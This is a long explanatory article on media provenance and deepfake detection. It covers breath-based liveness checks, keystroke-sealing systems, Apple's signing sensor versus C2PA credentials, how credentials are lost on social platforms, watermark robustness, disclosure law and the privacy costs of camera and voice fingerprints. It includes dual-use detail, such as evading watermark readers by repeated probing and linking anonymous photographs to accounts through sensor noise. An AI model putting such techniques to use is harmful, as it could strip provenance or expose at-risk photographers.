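A skilled impersonator would still pass, as would a person reading a chatbot's script, because the device establishes that a living person spoke, not who it was or who chose the words. A more elaborate attack might use a loudspeaker attached to a moving dummy. The listener also has to trust the maker's rule for how closely sound and movement must match. That rule is a detection threshold like any other, and the recipient can't tell from the signature whether a recording barely passed or passed easily.

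The device could reject some genuine speakers, because the vocal folds do not vibrate in a whisper and people who have had their larynx removed produce sound in other ways. Thick clothing or a passenger moving in the next seat might also disturb the radar. These cases would all need testing before a bank or an emergency service relied on the device, and there appear to be no independent figures for its error rates.

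### Sealing a document as it grows

For text, the physical event is typing. "Proof-of-process" systems try to show that a document was typed over time and that the record of the typing could not have been made afterwards. Witnessd is one such design by David Condrey, whose studies of keystroke timing and commercial interest in authorship checks were mentioned earlier.

The basic tool is a chain of hashes. Suppose the software seals an essay every few minutes. The first seal is a hash of the text so far and the keystroke log. Each later seal is a hash of the new text, the new part of the log and the previous seal. If the writer later changes the record of the opening minutes, every seal changes, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest seal can detect it.

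A chain alone does not prove that any time passed. A program could take a finished essay, invent ten drafts and compute a valid chain in less than a second. Witnessd therefore adds a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a known number of steps. A common version squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeats with that remainder. For example, starting with 5 and dividing by 33 gives 25, 31, 4 and 16. Each step needs the previous result, so using more computers cannot speed up the calculation. (Real systems use a huge divisor whose factors nobody knows, because the factors would provide a shortcut.) Checking the result is much faster than repeating all the steps.

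If the record of an essay contains two hours of such calculation, a forger needs roughly two hours to fabricate it, or less with a faster chip. Timestamps from an outside service tie the seals to real dates, so the forger cannot do the work later and backdate it.

Witnessd also inserts delays as the person types, each far too short to notice. It calculates each delay from the keystroke's number, a hash of the document up to that point and a secret. A checker with the secret can recalculate the delays and compare them with the log. Someone without the secret who adds plausible human timing to a finished text would get the delays wrong.

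The weak point is the writer's own computer, where all this happens. Condrey concedes in the 2026 paper *Witnessd* that an attacker who controls the core of the operating system can defeat the design, and that typing out an AI's text produces valid evidence. A security chip can make tampering harder but cannot prevent copy-typing. If software could feed in imitated typing rhythms as if they came from the keyboard, the imitations would not have to be good.

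Condrey ran 31,000 verification trials for the paper, and the system rejected the invalid proofs. These trials show that the software enforces its own rules, but they do not measure whether a determined student could cheat, and there seems to be no independent test of that. Condrey argues that, because of the record, an accuser has to be specific. Instead of voicing a vague suspicion that an essay is fake, the accuser must argue that the writer broke into the operating system, corrupted the timestamp service or copied the text. This defence works well against the first two accusations, but copying is by far the most likely of the three, and the seal does not make it less plausible.

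### A separate system or a shared standard

The sealed essay and the signed recording both depend on someone recognising the seal. C2PA provides a common format for signed records of photographs, but Apple built its own. Its paper gives two main reasons. The first is that C2PA records are attached after capture, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can mislead viewers, who have no way to detect it. The second is that the records can link a picture to the public identity of a person or device, which could endanger photographers in conflict zones.

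The objection to the editing chain is sound because, as with the flood picture, a reader has to trust that each program checked the previous version honestly. The privacy objection is only partly fair, because an ordinary Content Credential names a product and not the photographer. If a camera reuses the same certificate, its pictures can still be linked to each other, but the standard does not require makers to reuse certificates.

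| | Apple Reference Image | C2PA Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Sources covered | Main camera of two iPhone models | Cameras, phones, editing programs and AI generators from many companies |
| Signer of the published file | Apple | The maker of each device or program |
| Earliest capture time | Signed | Optional |
| Edits | Viewer compares the edited photo with the reference image | Each program adds a signed record |
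| Checking | Apple devices with 2026 software | Many tools, including a public website |

Apple's approach has no editing chain, so it avoids that problem. This works well for an investigator who wants to see what the sensor recorded, but less well for a newspaper. A newspaper publishes a cropped and brightened picture, so its readers would need the reference image beside it and an Apple device to check it on. Gregory reports that Apple has promised third-party viewers, and Apple already offers a programming interface for apps on its own systems. Until other viewers exist, a reader with an Android phone has to rely on someone else to check the image.

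One of Schneier's commenters argued that Apple could have done all of this within C2PA and gained compatibility with everyone else. That seems largely right. C2PA specifies how to package and sign statements about a file, and a maker can still protect the pixels earlier. Apple's servers could check the sensor's signature as they do now, then attach a C2PA manifest to the finished JPEG, signed under Apple's name without identifying the phone.

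Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a project in which special firmware in Canon cameras calculated a combined hash of the pixels and the metadata, signed it with a key from the factory, and attached the signature to the JPEG. The newsroom's software then recorded every later change, from a new caption to a Photoshop adjustment, in a C2PA manifest. The signature came later than Apple's, after the camera had processed the picture, so compromised firmware could have signed a false one. Signing at the sensor instead would remove that weakness and keep the edit history that a newspaper needs.

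## What survives sharing and what missing evidence means

A newspaper can publish a picture with its whole signed history, but many people will first see it on a social network or in a messaging app. These services usually make their own copy of the file, which may carry less evidence than the original. Viewers then have to decide what the missing evidence means.

### Manifests on social platforms

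The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) directly tested whether Content Credentials survive an upload. The newspaper generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers have to open. The note read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee.

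A platform processes ordinary uploads automatically, so even one clip probably shows what happened to most videos at the time.

Messaging can have the same effect. Goedecke's July 2026 blog post, *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, reports that a signed picture loses its manifest when someone sends it as a Facebook message and the recipient downloads it. To prevent this, platforms would have to change how they re-encode pictures and pay to store the manifests. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for ten billion pictures would fill a petabyte.

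Recompression breaks the hard binding, so the platform would have to keep the old manifest and also sign a new one recording what it did, as the newspaper's software did when it made a smaller copy of the flood picture. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that remove credentials. Japanese broadcasters cannot carry Content Credentials in the broadcast signal, according to Kodera's article *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026) on the news site ITmedia.

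### Sensor noise after resizing

Sensor noise is part of the picture itself, so a platform cannot remove it as easily as a manifest, but resizing and compression can weaken it. Suppose a service halves the width and height of a 12-megapixel photograph by merging every four pixels into one. If this weakens the sensor's pattern and the random noise equally, the correlation for a true match stays the same, say 0.003. But with a quarter of the pixels, the typical chance correlation doubles from 0.0003 to 0.0006. The PCE score therefore falls from 100 to 25, well below the usual threshold of 60, and compression would lower it further.

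Bertini, Sharma and Montesi (2020), in *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?*, found that enough of a camera's fingerprint can survive sharing to identify the camera. They used the front and rear cameras of six phones, two each from Apple, LG and Samsung. For each of the twelve cameras, they uploaded 50 photographs to 13 services, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and WeChat, and downloaded them again. They made a fingerprint from 33 original photographs and tested it on 17 downloaded ones. On every service, the method assigned almost all the downloaded photographs to the right camera.

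The results were worse when the fingerprint also came from downloaded pictures. WeChat gave the worst results for rear cameras, probably because it compresses large pictures heavily. It also shrank them to 1280 by 720 pixels, about 12 per cent of the original pixel count. When the team matched pictures across different services, most of the errors involved Instagram.

These results probably do not apply to current phones. The phones in the test date from 2011 to 2014, before manufacturers added most of the processing that now makes different phones' fingerprints resemble each other. The team also had only twelve cameras to tell apart. In *PRNU-Bench*, Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025) tested 126 sensors from newer cameras, phones and tablets, released up to 2024. They explain that resizing filters out fine detail, and they could still identify cameras from shrunken pictures, but much less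 reliably.

The standard score already did poorly at telling apart the recent phones that Loison and colleagues tested, and uploading would probably make this worse. Nobody seems to have recently repeated the 13-service test with phones like these.

### Breath sounds and typing logs

There also appears to be no published measurement of how many breath sounds survive sharing through a messaging app or social network. Some are probably lost, because breaths are quieter than speech and noise-reduction software may remove them as background noise. Trimming also leaves fewer breaths to check, since a ten-second clip contains only one or two.

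Losing breath sounds has worse consequences than losing sensor noise. An examiner who finds no match between a file's sensor noise and a camera should draw no conclusion, but a breath detector may treat missing breaths as a sign of synthesis. An app that removed quiet sounds could therefore make a genuine voice message look synthetic.

A typing log doesn't travel with the text. If a student copies an essay from Google Docs into an e-mail, the log stays in Google Docs. The student can still show the log to a teacher later, but a stranger who finds the essay online has no log to check. Copying can also separate a document's contents from its signed record. Goedecke gives the example of a spreadsheet that ChatGPT created and tagged as AI-generated. Anyone can copy its contents into a new file, and the new file's record would then suggest that a person made it.

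| Evidence | After recompression or resizing | After a screenshot | Measured after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hash no longer matches, manifest often missing | Missing | All eight platforms removed it (2025) |
| Sensor noise | Weaker | Probably weaker | Older phones still matched on 13 services (2020) |
| Breath sounds | Probably fewer detectable | Does not apply | No published test found |
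| Typing log | Stays in the writing software | Stays in the writing software | No test needed |

### Labels on social networks

A platform can read a credential, show its users a label and then discard the credential. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how often platforms show such labels. For an audit published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33 per cent). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent.

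Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its report, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that every platform except Instagram had improved. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), explains many of the remaining gaps. The IPTC sets technical standards for the news industry, including a metadata field that records whether a picture is AI-generated. Meta's generator wrote this field into ordinary metadata, while Google and OpenAI put the same information into manifests that followed different versions of the C2PA standard.

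| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Manifests, but not the ordinary field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The ordinary field and OpenAI's manifests, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About half | All OpenAI content, but not the ordinary field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the ordinary field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | The ordinary field, but apparently not manifests |

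LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one of the three companies, so their scores were identical. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. That would help with honest users, but anyone can edit ordinary metadata. A malicious user could add the AI field to a genuine photograph, and a platform that relied on the field would label the photograph as AI.

The March figures may be out of date because platforms have continued to change their systems. In May 2026 YouTube announced that it would automatically label videos with significant AI use (EMARKETER, *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026), and X was testing automatic detection and labelling in November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). The March figures also cover only labels on AI content,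 so they do not show whether a photographer's camera credential would reach anyone.

### Signed pictures on news sites

News sites have more control over their files than people who post on social media, and more reason to show where their pictures come from. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a regular crawl of news sites. On 1 July 2026 the crawler found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent. It had found four on 19 May, five on 3 June and 15 on 15 June.

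Of the 15 manifests, 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one was attached to an image that had changed after signing. IPTC says such changes usually happen when a delivery network re-encodes a picture.

The 15 images are even weaker evidence about signed photographs than the total suggests. OpenAI signed six of them, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. None of the signers was a camera maker, and four of the images came from IPTC's own website. Without those four, the share is 0.16 per cent. The crawler could not distinguish publishers that never received a manifest from those whose software had removed one.

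Goedecke cites a similar figure from the photo-analysis service FotoForensics. Of the 900,000 images it processes each year, about 600, or 0.07 per cent, are signed, and nearly all of those are AI-generated. People tend to upload suspicious pictures to such a service, so its figure may not be typical either, but both sources suggest that a reader is very unlikely to come across a photograph with a camera's signature.

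### Finding a lost manifest

If a platform removes a manifest, a soft binding (a watermark or a content fingerprint) can still link the picture to a copy of the manifest stored online. How well a watermark does this depends on how the picture has been changed. Jia and colleagues compare several watermarks on a shared test. The table shows how often a detector found each one after different changes, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. "Regeneration" means an AI model redrew the picture while keeping its appearance.

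| Watermark | Regeneration | Edit to the whole image | Edit to one part | Conversion to video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN (2019) | 11.3% | 14.8% | 45.6% | 3.2% |
| TrustMark (2023) | 21.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% | 39.6% |
| VINE-R (2025) | 99.8% | 93.0% | 96.5% | 36.3% |

These changes are harsher than ordinary recompression, so the figures don't estimate how often watermarks survive on Facebook or WhatsApp. They show that watermarks have improved a great deal, but a mark can survive one change and not another. Even VINE-R disappeared from nearly two thirds of the images that an AI model turned into video.

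According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), OpenAI combines C2PA manifests with Google's SynthID watermark and offers a checking service for supported images. It urges companies that use such systems to test whether the signals survive routine re-encoding, cropping and messaging.

A very simple content fingerprint divides the picture into four squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. If the squares have brightness values of 200, 180, 40 and 60, the average is 120 and the code is 1100. Recompression might change the values to 198, 183, 44 and 57, but the code would stay the same. Real fingerprints are longer and more sophisticated, but they also work by ignoring small changes.

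Painting out a street sign might leave an image's fingerprint unchanged, and two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches. The reviewer needs stored copies or thumbnails to compare, which raises the cost, especially for video.

### Microsoft's analysis of combinations

In February 2026 Microsoft published an analysis by Young and colleagues of how well manifests, watermarks and fingerprints work together. They assumed that a cloud service had generated a picture, signed it and added a watermark, and that databases linked the watermark's identifier and the picture's fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest. They then considered what a checking tool might find after various attacks and errors.

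The tool may find a manifest that matches the picture, one that doesn't match, or none. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five possible results each, such as a match whose manifest is missing from the database. Multiplying these gives 75 combinations, of which Young and colleagues list 60, presumably because the others cannot occur. Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence, and all of them fall into one of two situations:

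- The picture has a valid manifest whose hash matches the file.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

A fingerprint never provides high confidence by itself. Young and colleagues consider it useful for investigators who can examine each match.

Recovering a manifest through a watermark still requires an exact hash match, which greatly limits its value for shared pictures. It works if a program removed the manifest but left the rest of the file unchanged. If a social network also recompressed the picture, the result has low confidence.

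Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave weaker ones to investigators. This would keep forged watermarks from misleading the public, but the tools would then show nothing for most pictures on social media. Young and colleagues expect most files to get a "no confidence" result until signing is more common.

A public watermark reader also lets an attacker alter a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the watermark disappears. Young and colleagues suggest using several watermarks or separate keys before making a reader public.

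The analysis applies better to an AI company than to a photographer. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence, because its owner may control the software that signs the picture. They recommend secure hardware inside the camera, and Apple has since taken this approach with its signing image sensor.

### How the spread of fakes changes a trace

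Even if a trace survives perfectly, its value depends on how common fakes are. In the best result for the breath and voice markers tested in Brno, the detector wrongly rejected 21.4 per cent of genuine recordings and accepted the same share of fakes. If it checked 1,000 recordings, 100 of them fake, it would accept about 707 of the 900 genuine ones and 21 of the fakes. About 97 per cent of the recordings it accepted would therefore be genuine.

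The next table repeats the calculation as fakes become more common.

| Fakes per 1,000 recordings | Genuine recordings that pass | Fakes that pass | A recording that passes is genuine | A recording that fails is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 707 | 21 | 97% | 29% |
| 500 | 393 | 107 | 79% | 79% |
| 900 | 79 | 193 | 29% | 97% |

The detector's accuracy is the same in every row, so passing the test always multiplies the odds that a recording is genuine by about 3.7 (78.6 divided by 21.4). If genuine recordings outnumber fakes nine to one, a pass raises the odds to 33 to one, but if fakes outnumber genuine recordings nine to one, a recording that passes is still more likely to be fake.

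The figures in the last column matter to people accused of faking a recording. When only one recording in ten is fake, 71 per cent of those that fail the test are genuine. Even a much better detector has this problem when fakes are rare. Jia and colleagues give the example of one that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine items. If 1 per cent of all items are fake, fewer than half of the items it flags are fake.

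These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that someone picks recordings at random, has no other evidence, and faces the same error rates as fakes spread. The last assumption is probably too generous, because newer generators may imitate breathing better and the Brno detector did worse on unfamiliar material. Disputed recordings are also not a random sample, and a reporter who knows who made a recording has much better evidence than the overall share of fakes.

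### What a missing signature means

For signed photographs, the calculation depends less on detection than on how many genuine pictures carry a signature. Suppose there are 100,000 real photographs and 100,000 fakes, and no fake carries a valid camera credential, so any photograph with one is real. If 0.22 per cent of the real photographs are signed, 99,780 real ones and 100,000 fakes are unsigned. An unsigned image is therefore real 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent before anyone checked for a credential.

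| Real photographs that arrive signed | Unsigned real photographs | Unsigned fakes | An unsigned image is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 99,780 | 100,000 | 49.9% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 33% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9% |

This supports Goedecke's argument that a missing signature means little until nearly every real photograph has one. Goedecke thinks reaching that point would require every camera and phone maker to sign pictures by default and every social media company to keep the manifests.

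A photograph reaches viewers with its credentials only if it was signed and the platform kept the manifest, so the two rates multiply. If 90 per cent of real photographs were signed but platforms kept only one manifest in ten, 9 per cent would arrive signed. An unsigned image would then be real about 48 per cent of the time, so signing would help viewers on those platforms very little.

This calculation is also an illustration. The 0.22 per cent comes from a crawl in which camera makers had signed none of the images, so the true share of signed photographs is probably lower. The assumption that half of all images are fake is arbitrary. The assumption that fakes never carry a camera credential is false, as the Nikon case showed, and the error matters most when signatures are rare. Suppose one fake in 1,000 had a valid camera credential, perhaps because someone had photographed a screen. There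 would then be 100 signed fakes and, at 0.22 per cent, 220 signed real photographs, so a signed image would be real 69 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of real photographs were signed, the figure would be 99.9 per cent with the same 100 signed fakes.

### Honest work without a signature

Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of media without provenance as signed media becomes familiar, even though the unsigned media itself has not changed. They cite the human rights organisation WITNESS, which has warned of a divide between content with provenance and content without it.

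Goldman (2025) reports a similar concern in *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*. Signing is technically optional, but work by people who opt out could be marked as less trustworthy.

The 9 per cent in the table is also an average that may be badly wrong for a particular place. Suppose 90 per cent of real photographs worldwide arrive signed, but only 5 per cent of those from a region where people have older phones. If half the images from that region are fake, an unsigned one is real 49 per cent of the time, but a viewer using the worldwide figure would estimate 9 per cent. Photographs of atrocities may well come from such places, and some photographers will have removed the record to protect themselves.

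Jia and colleagues point out that "no credential" can mean three things: nobody issued a credential, something removed it during sharing, or a credential is present but no longer valid. They want tools to show an explicit "unknown" result so that viewers do not mistake missing information for evidence of fraud. Young and colleagues likewise want more research on how to display results without discrediting honest media. While signatures are rare, better wording can keep viewers from wrongly suspecting unsigned media. If nearly all real photographs were signed, suspicion of an unsigned one would be partly justified, and an "unknown" label would not help its photographer much.

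### True recordings labelled as AI

Labels can also give people a reason to dismiss genuine recordings. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, such as erasing a small object. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because the tool correctly signs a record stating that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform reduces this record to the label "AI", the whole photograph looks synthetic.

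Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the original thumbnail and the edited area, which would make the attack much less effective. They also want platforms to let users download the full manifest. But a viewer scrolling through a feed may see only the label.

The same thing happens by accident. *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít's article on the Czech site Root.cz, describes labels such as "Made with AI" appearing on ordinary photographs. An appeal process would help, and YouTube lets creators dispute its automatic labels. According to EMARKETER, however, they can't dispute labels on videos made with Google's own AI tools or videos whose C2PA data identifies them as entirely AI-generated. The C2PA exception is reasonable if the data is right, but a creator would have no way to challenge a wrong or maliciously added record.

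### Disclosure law in the EU and California

Governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make synthetic sound, images, video and text detectable through a machine-readable mark, as far as this is technically feasible. Young and colleagues, writing in January 2026, gave August 2026 as the starting date, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. (In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market longer to comply.)

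California's AI Transparency Act also covers platforms and cameras. The table lists its main duties as Young and colleagues described them in January, when the legislature was still amending the act.

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | AI providers | Offer a visible label, add a hidden one, and provide a public tool that detects their own content |
| January 2027 | Large platforms | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
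| January 2027 | Services that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add lasting disclosures |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option to include provenance data |

The duty on platforms could have the greatest effect on whether credentials survive, because it addresses the step at which all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed them. But Young and colleagues worry that the wording might let a platform comply by displaying any provenance data in a widely used format, including ordinary metadata that anyone can edit.

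They also consider some of the law's demands unachievable. California requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but beginners can already erase visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove the best hidden ones. The detection tools are not yet dependable either. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

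Text is even harder to mark. Masnick's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun watermarking its AI's text because of the EU rules. Paraphrasing can defeat such watermarks, and they are less reliable in short passages. Masnick also objects that a label showing only that someone used AI treats people who use it to write in a second language or because of a disability the same as people who use it to deceive.

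Goedecke thinks it is useless to mark only AI images, because anyone who wants to pass one off as a photograph can remove the mark. That goes a little too far, since many people share AI images without trying to hide their origin. Suppose that there are as many fake images as real ones, and that 60 per cent of the fakes arrive with a readable mark. An unmarked image is then real 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without any marks. But the unmarked fakes would include most of those made by people who intend to deceive.

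California's camera rule comes closer to what Goedecke wants, but it requires cameras to offer signing as an option, not to sign by default. If half of all images were fake, 10 per cent of photographers switched signing on and platforms kept every manifest, an unsigned image would still have a 47 per cent chance of being real.

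## What each method reveals about people

Signing a photo publishes extra information with it, but even an unsigned photo carries the sensor's noise pattern, usually without the photographer knowing. How much a method affects privacy depends on what it discloses, who can see it, whether the person can refuse, and whether anyone can undo the disclosure.

| Evidence | What it can disclose | Who can see it | Can the person refuse? | Can anyone undo it? |
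|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Which pictures came from one camera | Anyone with enough of the pictures | Only by removing the pattern before posting | Not in copies already online |
| Voice and breath | Who is speaking, possibly signs of illness | Anyone with the recording | Only by staying silent or disguising the voice | No |
| Typing log | Who is typing, deleted drafts, possibly signs of illness | Whoever runs the logging software | Sometimes | By deleting the log |
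| Content Credential | Device, time and edits, sometimes place and name | Anyone with the file, and any online store of manifests | Usually | Partly |
| Apple reference image | The unedited picture and the time of capture | Anyone with the file; Apple can also link it to a sensor | Yes | Not in copies already online |

### Linking an anonymous photograph to an account

Suppose someone anonymously posts a photograph of police officers beating a protester, and the police have 20 suspects. They download 30 pictures from each suspect's public social media account, estimate a camera fingerprint from each set, and score the anonymous photograph against all of them. They don't need the suspects' phones or co-operation, because a set of pictures from the same camera is enough to make a reference fingerprint (Bourquard and Yan, 2022, *Differential imaging forensics*).

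Some published tests of sensor noise in effect tested how well pictures can be linked. In 2009, Goljan and colleagues recognised nearly all true matches using only pictures that strangers had posted on Flickr. Bertini and colleagues could also match pictures from one social network with pictures from another, though less reliably than with original files.

With 20 suspects and the 2009 false positive rate of one in 42,000, the chance of wrongly matching any of them is about one in 2,100. If the police searched ten million accounts, they would get about 240 false matches. For cameras of that period, the method was much better suited to checking existing suspects than to searching a whole platform.

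Newer phones make wrong links more likely. Iuliani and colleagues found that 8.5 per cent of pictures from other people's iPhone 11 Pros matched the fingerprint of a given owner's phone. If 20 suspects all had that model and none of them took the photograph, one or two would match on average. Phone processing therefore makes photographers somewhat harder to trace but also exposes innocent people to suspicion. Removing the patterns that phones share, as Loison and colleagues do, would reduce the wrong links and make the correct ones easier to find.

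Bourquard and Yan add that the pattern is easy to remove from a picture, but the photographer has to know about it and remove it before posting. A new phone has a new pattern, but buying one doesn't change the pattern in pictures taken with the old phone.

*Web Photo Source Identification based on Neural Enhanced Camera Fingerprint* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design meant to stop forgers from estimating a phone's camera fingerprint from its owner's public pictures. The phone publishes only the even rows of pixels, and software fills in the gaps. The odd rows stay private and provide the fingerprint. The owner can then show that a picture matches the phone by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it.

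This should make forgery harder, but the published pictures still share the pattern of the even rows, so someone might be able to link them to each other. Qian and colleagues argue that JPEG compression removes or badly damages the fine detail that a fingerprint needs. But the 2009 test worked well using only JPEG files, so compression alone is weak protection, at least for older cameras. Qian and colleagues' neural network cut the identification error from 40.62 to 2.345 per cent, but they tested it on raw files from 30 phones, which are much easier to match than pictures from social media.

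### Voice, breath and pulse

Speaker recognition software turns a recording into a list of a few hundred numbers, which depend on features such as the pitch of the voice and the resonances of the throat and mouth. It then compares this list with lists from known speakers. In a simplified example with two numbers per voice, an anonymous recording gives (0.8, 0.6) and one podcaster's voice gives (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Another podcaster's voice gives (−0.6, 0.8), which scores 0. Anyone who has spoken in a public video has already supplied the recording the software needs for this comparison.

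Breathing can also help identify a speaker. In *Speaker identification from the sound of the human breath* (2017), Zhao, Gao and Singh explain that a person who inhales quickly while talking opens the whole vocal tract, and the rush of air makes a sound that depends on the tract's shape. They found that these sounds alone could identify speakers accurately. They also argue that breaths are harder to disguise than speech because people have less conscious control over them.

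If a witness uses voice conversion software to hide their voice, a detector might classify the recording as synthetic. The disguise might also be incomplete, since earlier research suggested that voice conversion keeps the original speaker's breathing patterns. Nobody seems to have tested whether those patterns can identify the speaker.

The same measurements may reveal something about health. Clinicians study voice disorders using jitter and shimmer, two of the 36 markers that Staněk and colleagues calculated. Software can also read the heart rate from a video of the face, as Fraunhofer's researchers did. People who agree to an on-camera interview probably haven't considered that the video could reveal their heart rate.

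A test for a living speaker doesn't have to keep everything it records. Software could count nine breaths a minute, store that number and delete the recording. The number alone wouldn't identify the speaker, because many people breathe at that rate. Similarly, a microphone with a radar could sign a "matched" result without storing the movements of the speaker's chest. The user would have to trust the maker not to keep the data.

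### Typing as an identifier

Typing rhythm can identify people fairly well, as Niu and colleagues showed with their tool for catching paid helpers in Duolingo tests. Any website can log the timing of visitors' keystrokes on its pages, so a company that ran both an anonymous forum and an e-mail service could try to match the forum's writers to named customers. At the tool's false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a search of 100,000 customers would produce about 1,000 wrong matches, so the company would need other clues.

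Typing may also reveal illness. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (Giancardo et al., 2016) describes software that measured how long people held down each key during normal computer use. From these times alone, it distinguished 42 people with early Parkinson's disease from 43 without it, with an AUC of 0.81. This is not accurate enough to diagnose anyone, but an insurer or employer might still be interested in the result. Software for checking authorship typically logs the same key presses and releases.

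A full log also contains every sentence the writer deleted. A student might type an angry remark about a teacher and delete it, and the teacher could then see it in the replay. The student can refuse to share the log only if the school offers another way to prove authorship, such as a conversation about the essay.

### Biometric law

A camera maker can replace a stolen signing key, but people cannot replace their voices, and a typing rhythm is a habit that is hard to change. Illinois legislators gave this reason for the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, noting that people can change a compromised social security number but have no recourse once their biometrics are compromised.

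The Illinois act covers a short list of identifiers, including fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans. A company must give written notice and get a written release before collecting them, and must destroy them on a schedule. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks these rules negligently and $5,000 if it does so intentionally or recklessly. A speaker recognition profile is a voiceprint, but the list does not include typing rhythm.

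The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data to include behaviour as well as physical features, so a typing profile can qualify. The strictest rules apply when an organisation processes such data to identify a person uniquely, which requires explicit consent or another justification from a limited list. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful when a student would fail a course by refusing.

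A breath detector that checks only whether a speaker is human probably falls outside the strictest rules on biometrics. The recording is still personal data, and the GDPR's strict rules on health data could apply if the software inferred an illness. A camera fingerprint describes a sensor, so neither law treats it as biometric. It probably becomes personal data under the GDPR once someone links it to a named account.

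Neither law would do much to restrict the police in the example above. The GDPR leaves criminal investigations to a separate EU directive, and the Illinois act exempts state and local government. A security service in another country can ignore both.

### Information inside a Content Credential

The World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit research group, published the most detailed study of what Content Credentials disclose, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, in 2025. According to the study, a manifest can include latitude, longitude, altitude, times, camera and lens models, crops, deletions and a map of the distance to each part of a scene. What it includes depends on the device or program and its settings.

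People who look at a picture online usually see only a short label. According to the forum, every system that handles the file can read the whole manifest, apart from anything someone has removed. A photographer who checks the label may therefore not notice that an advertising platform can read the coordinates of their home.

Earlier versions of a picture can also remain in the manifest. If an editor blurs a bystander's face, the camera's signed thumbnail may still show it unless the editor removes the thumbnail too. Apple's reference images have a similar drawback because they serve as proof of what the sensor captured. Gregory points out that anything the photographer erases from the ordinary photo remains in the reference image, whatever the reason for erasing it.

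Copies of a file's manifest may be stored elsewhere. The forum found few such repositories in 2025, but one global content delivery network stored transformed images with their credentials, and a prototype put searchable manifests in a distributed file system. These copies help a reader whose file has lost its manifest. They could also undermine a photographer's decision to remove the manifest for safety, since a stranger could use a watermark left in the pixels to find the stored copy.

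### A separate signature for identity

C2PA's designers wanted to separate how a file was made from who made it, partly to protect creators at risk. Version 2.0 removed personal identity from C2PA's main signature, and a month later the Creator Assertions Working Group started work on a separate signature for people and organisations.

An intermediary, called an identity claims aggregator, can connect a name to a picture. It works as follows:

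1. The aggregator collects proofs of identity from services such as social networks and companies that check identity documents.
2. It verifies each proof and may store the results.
3. When the person makes a picture with a participating tool, the aggregator creates a credential that ties the verified identity to that particular file.

Proofs of identity can include a driving licence, membership of a professional body, a social media account or a digital wallet. A photographer who uses only a pseudonymous account can keep their legal name out of the file. But the aggregator may know several of the photographer's identities, so the photographer has to trust it not to sell, leak or hand over the links between them.

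Industry pressure could weaken the separation between C2PA and the identity signature. Kaptur, a trade publication on imaging technology, reported from a summit in Toronto in April 2026 that a draft statement from the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries called C2PA alone insufficient. The industries asked for the identity signature to accompany it in every tool for creative work. That makes sense for a news agency, but people who need to stay anonymous may use the same tools.

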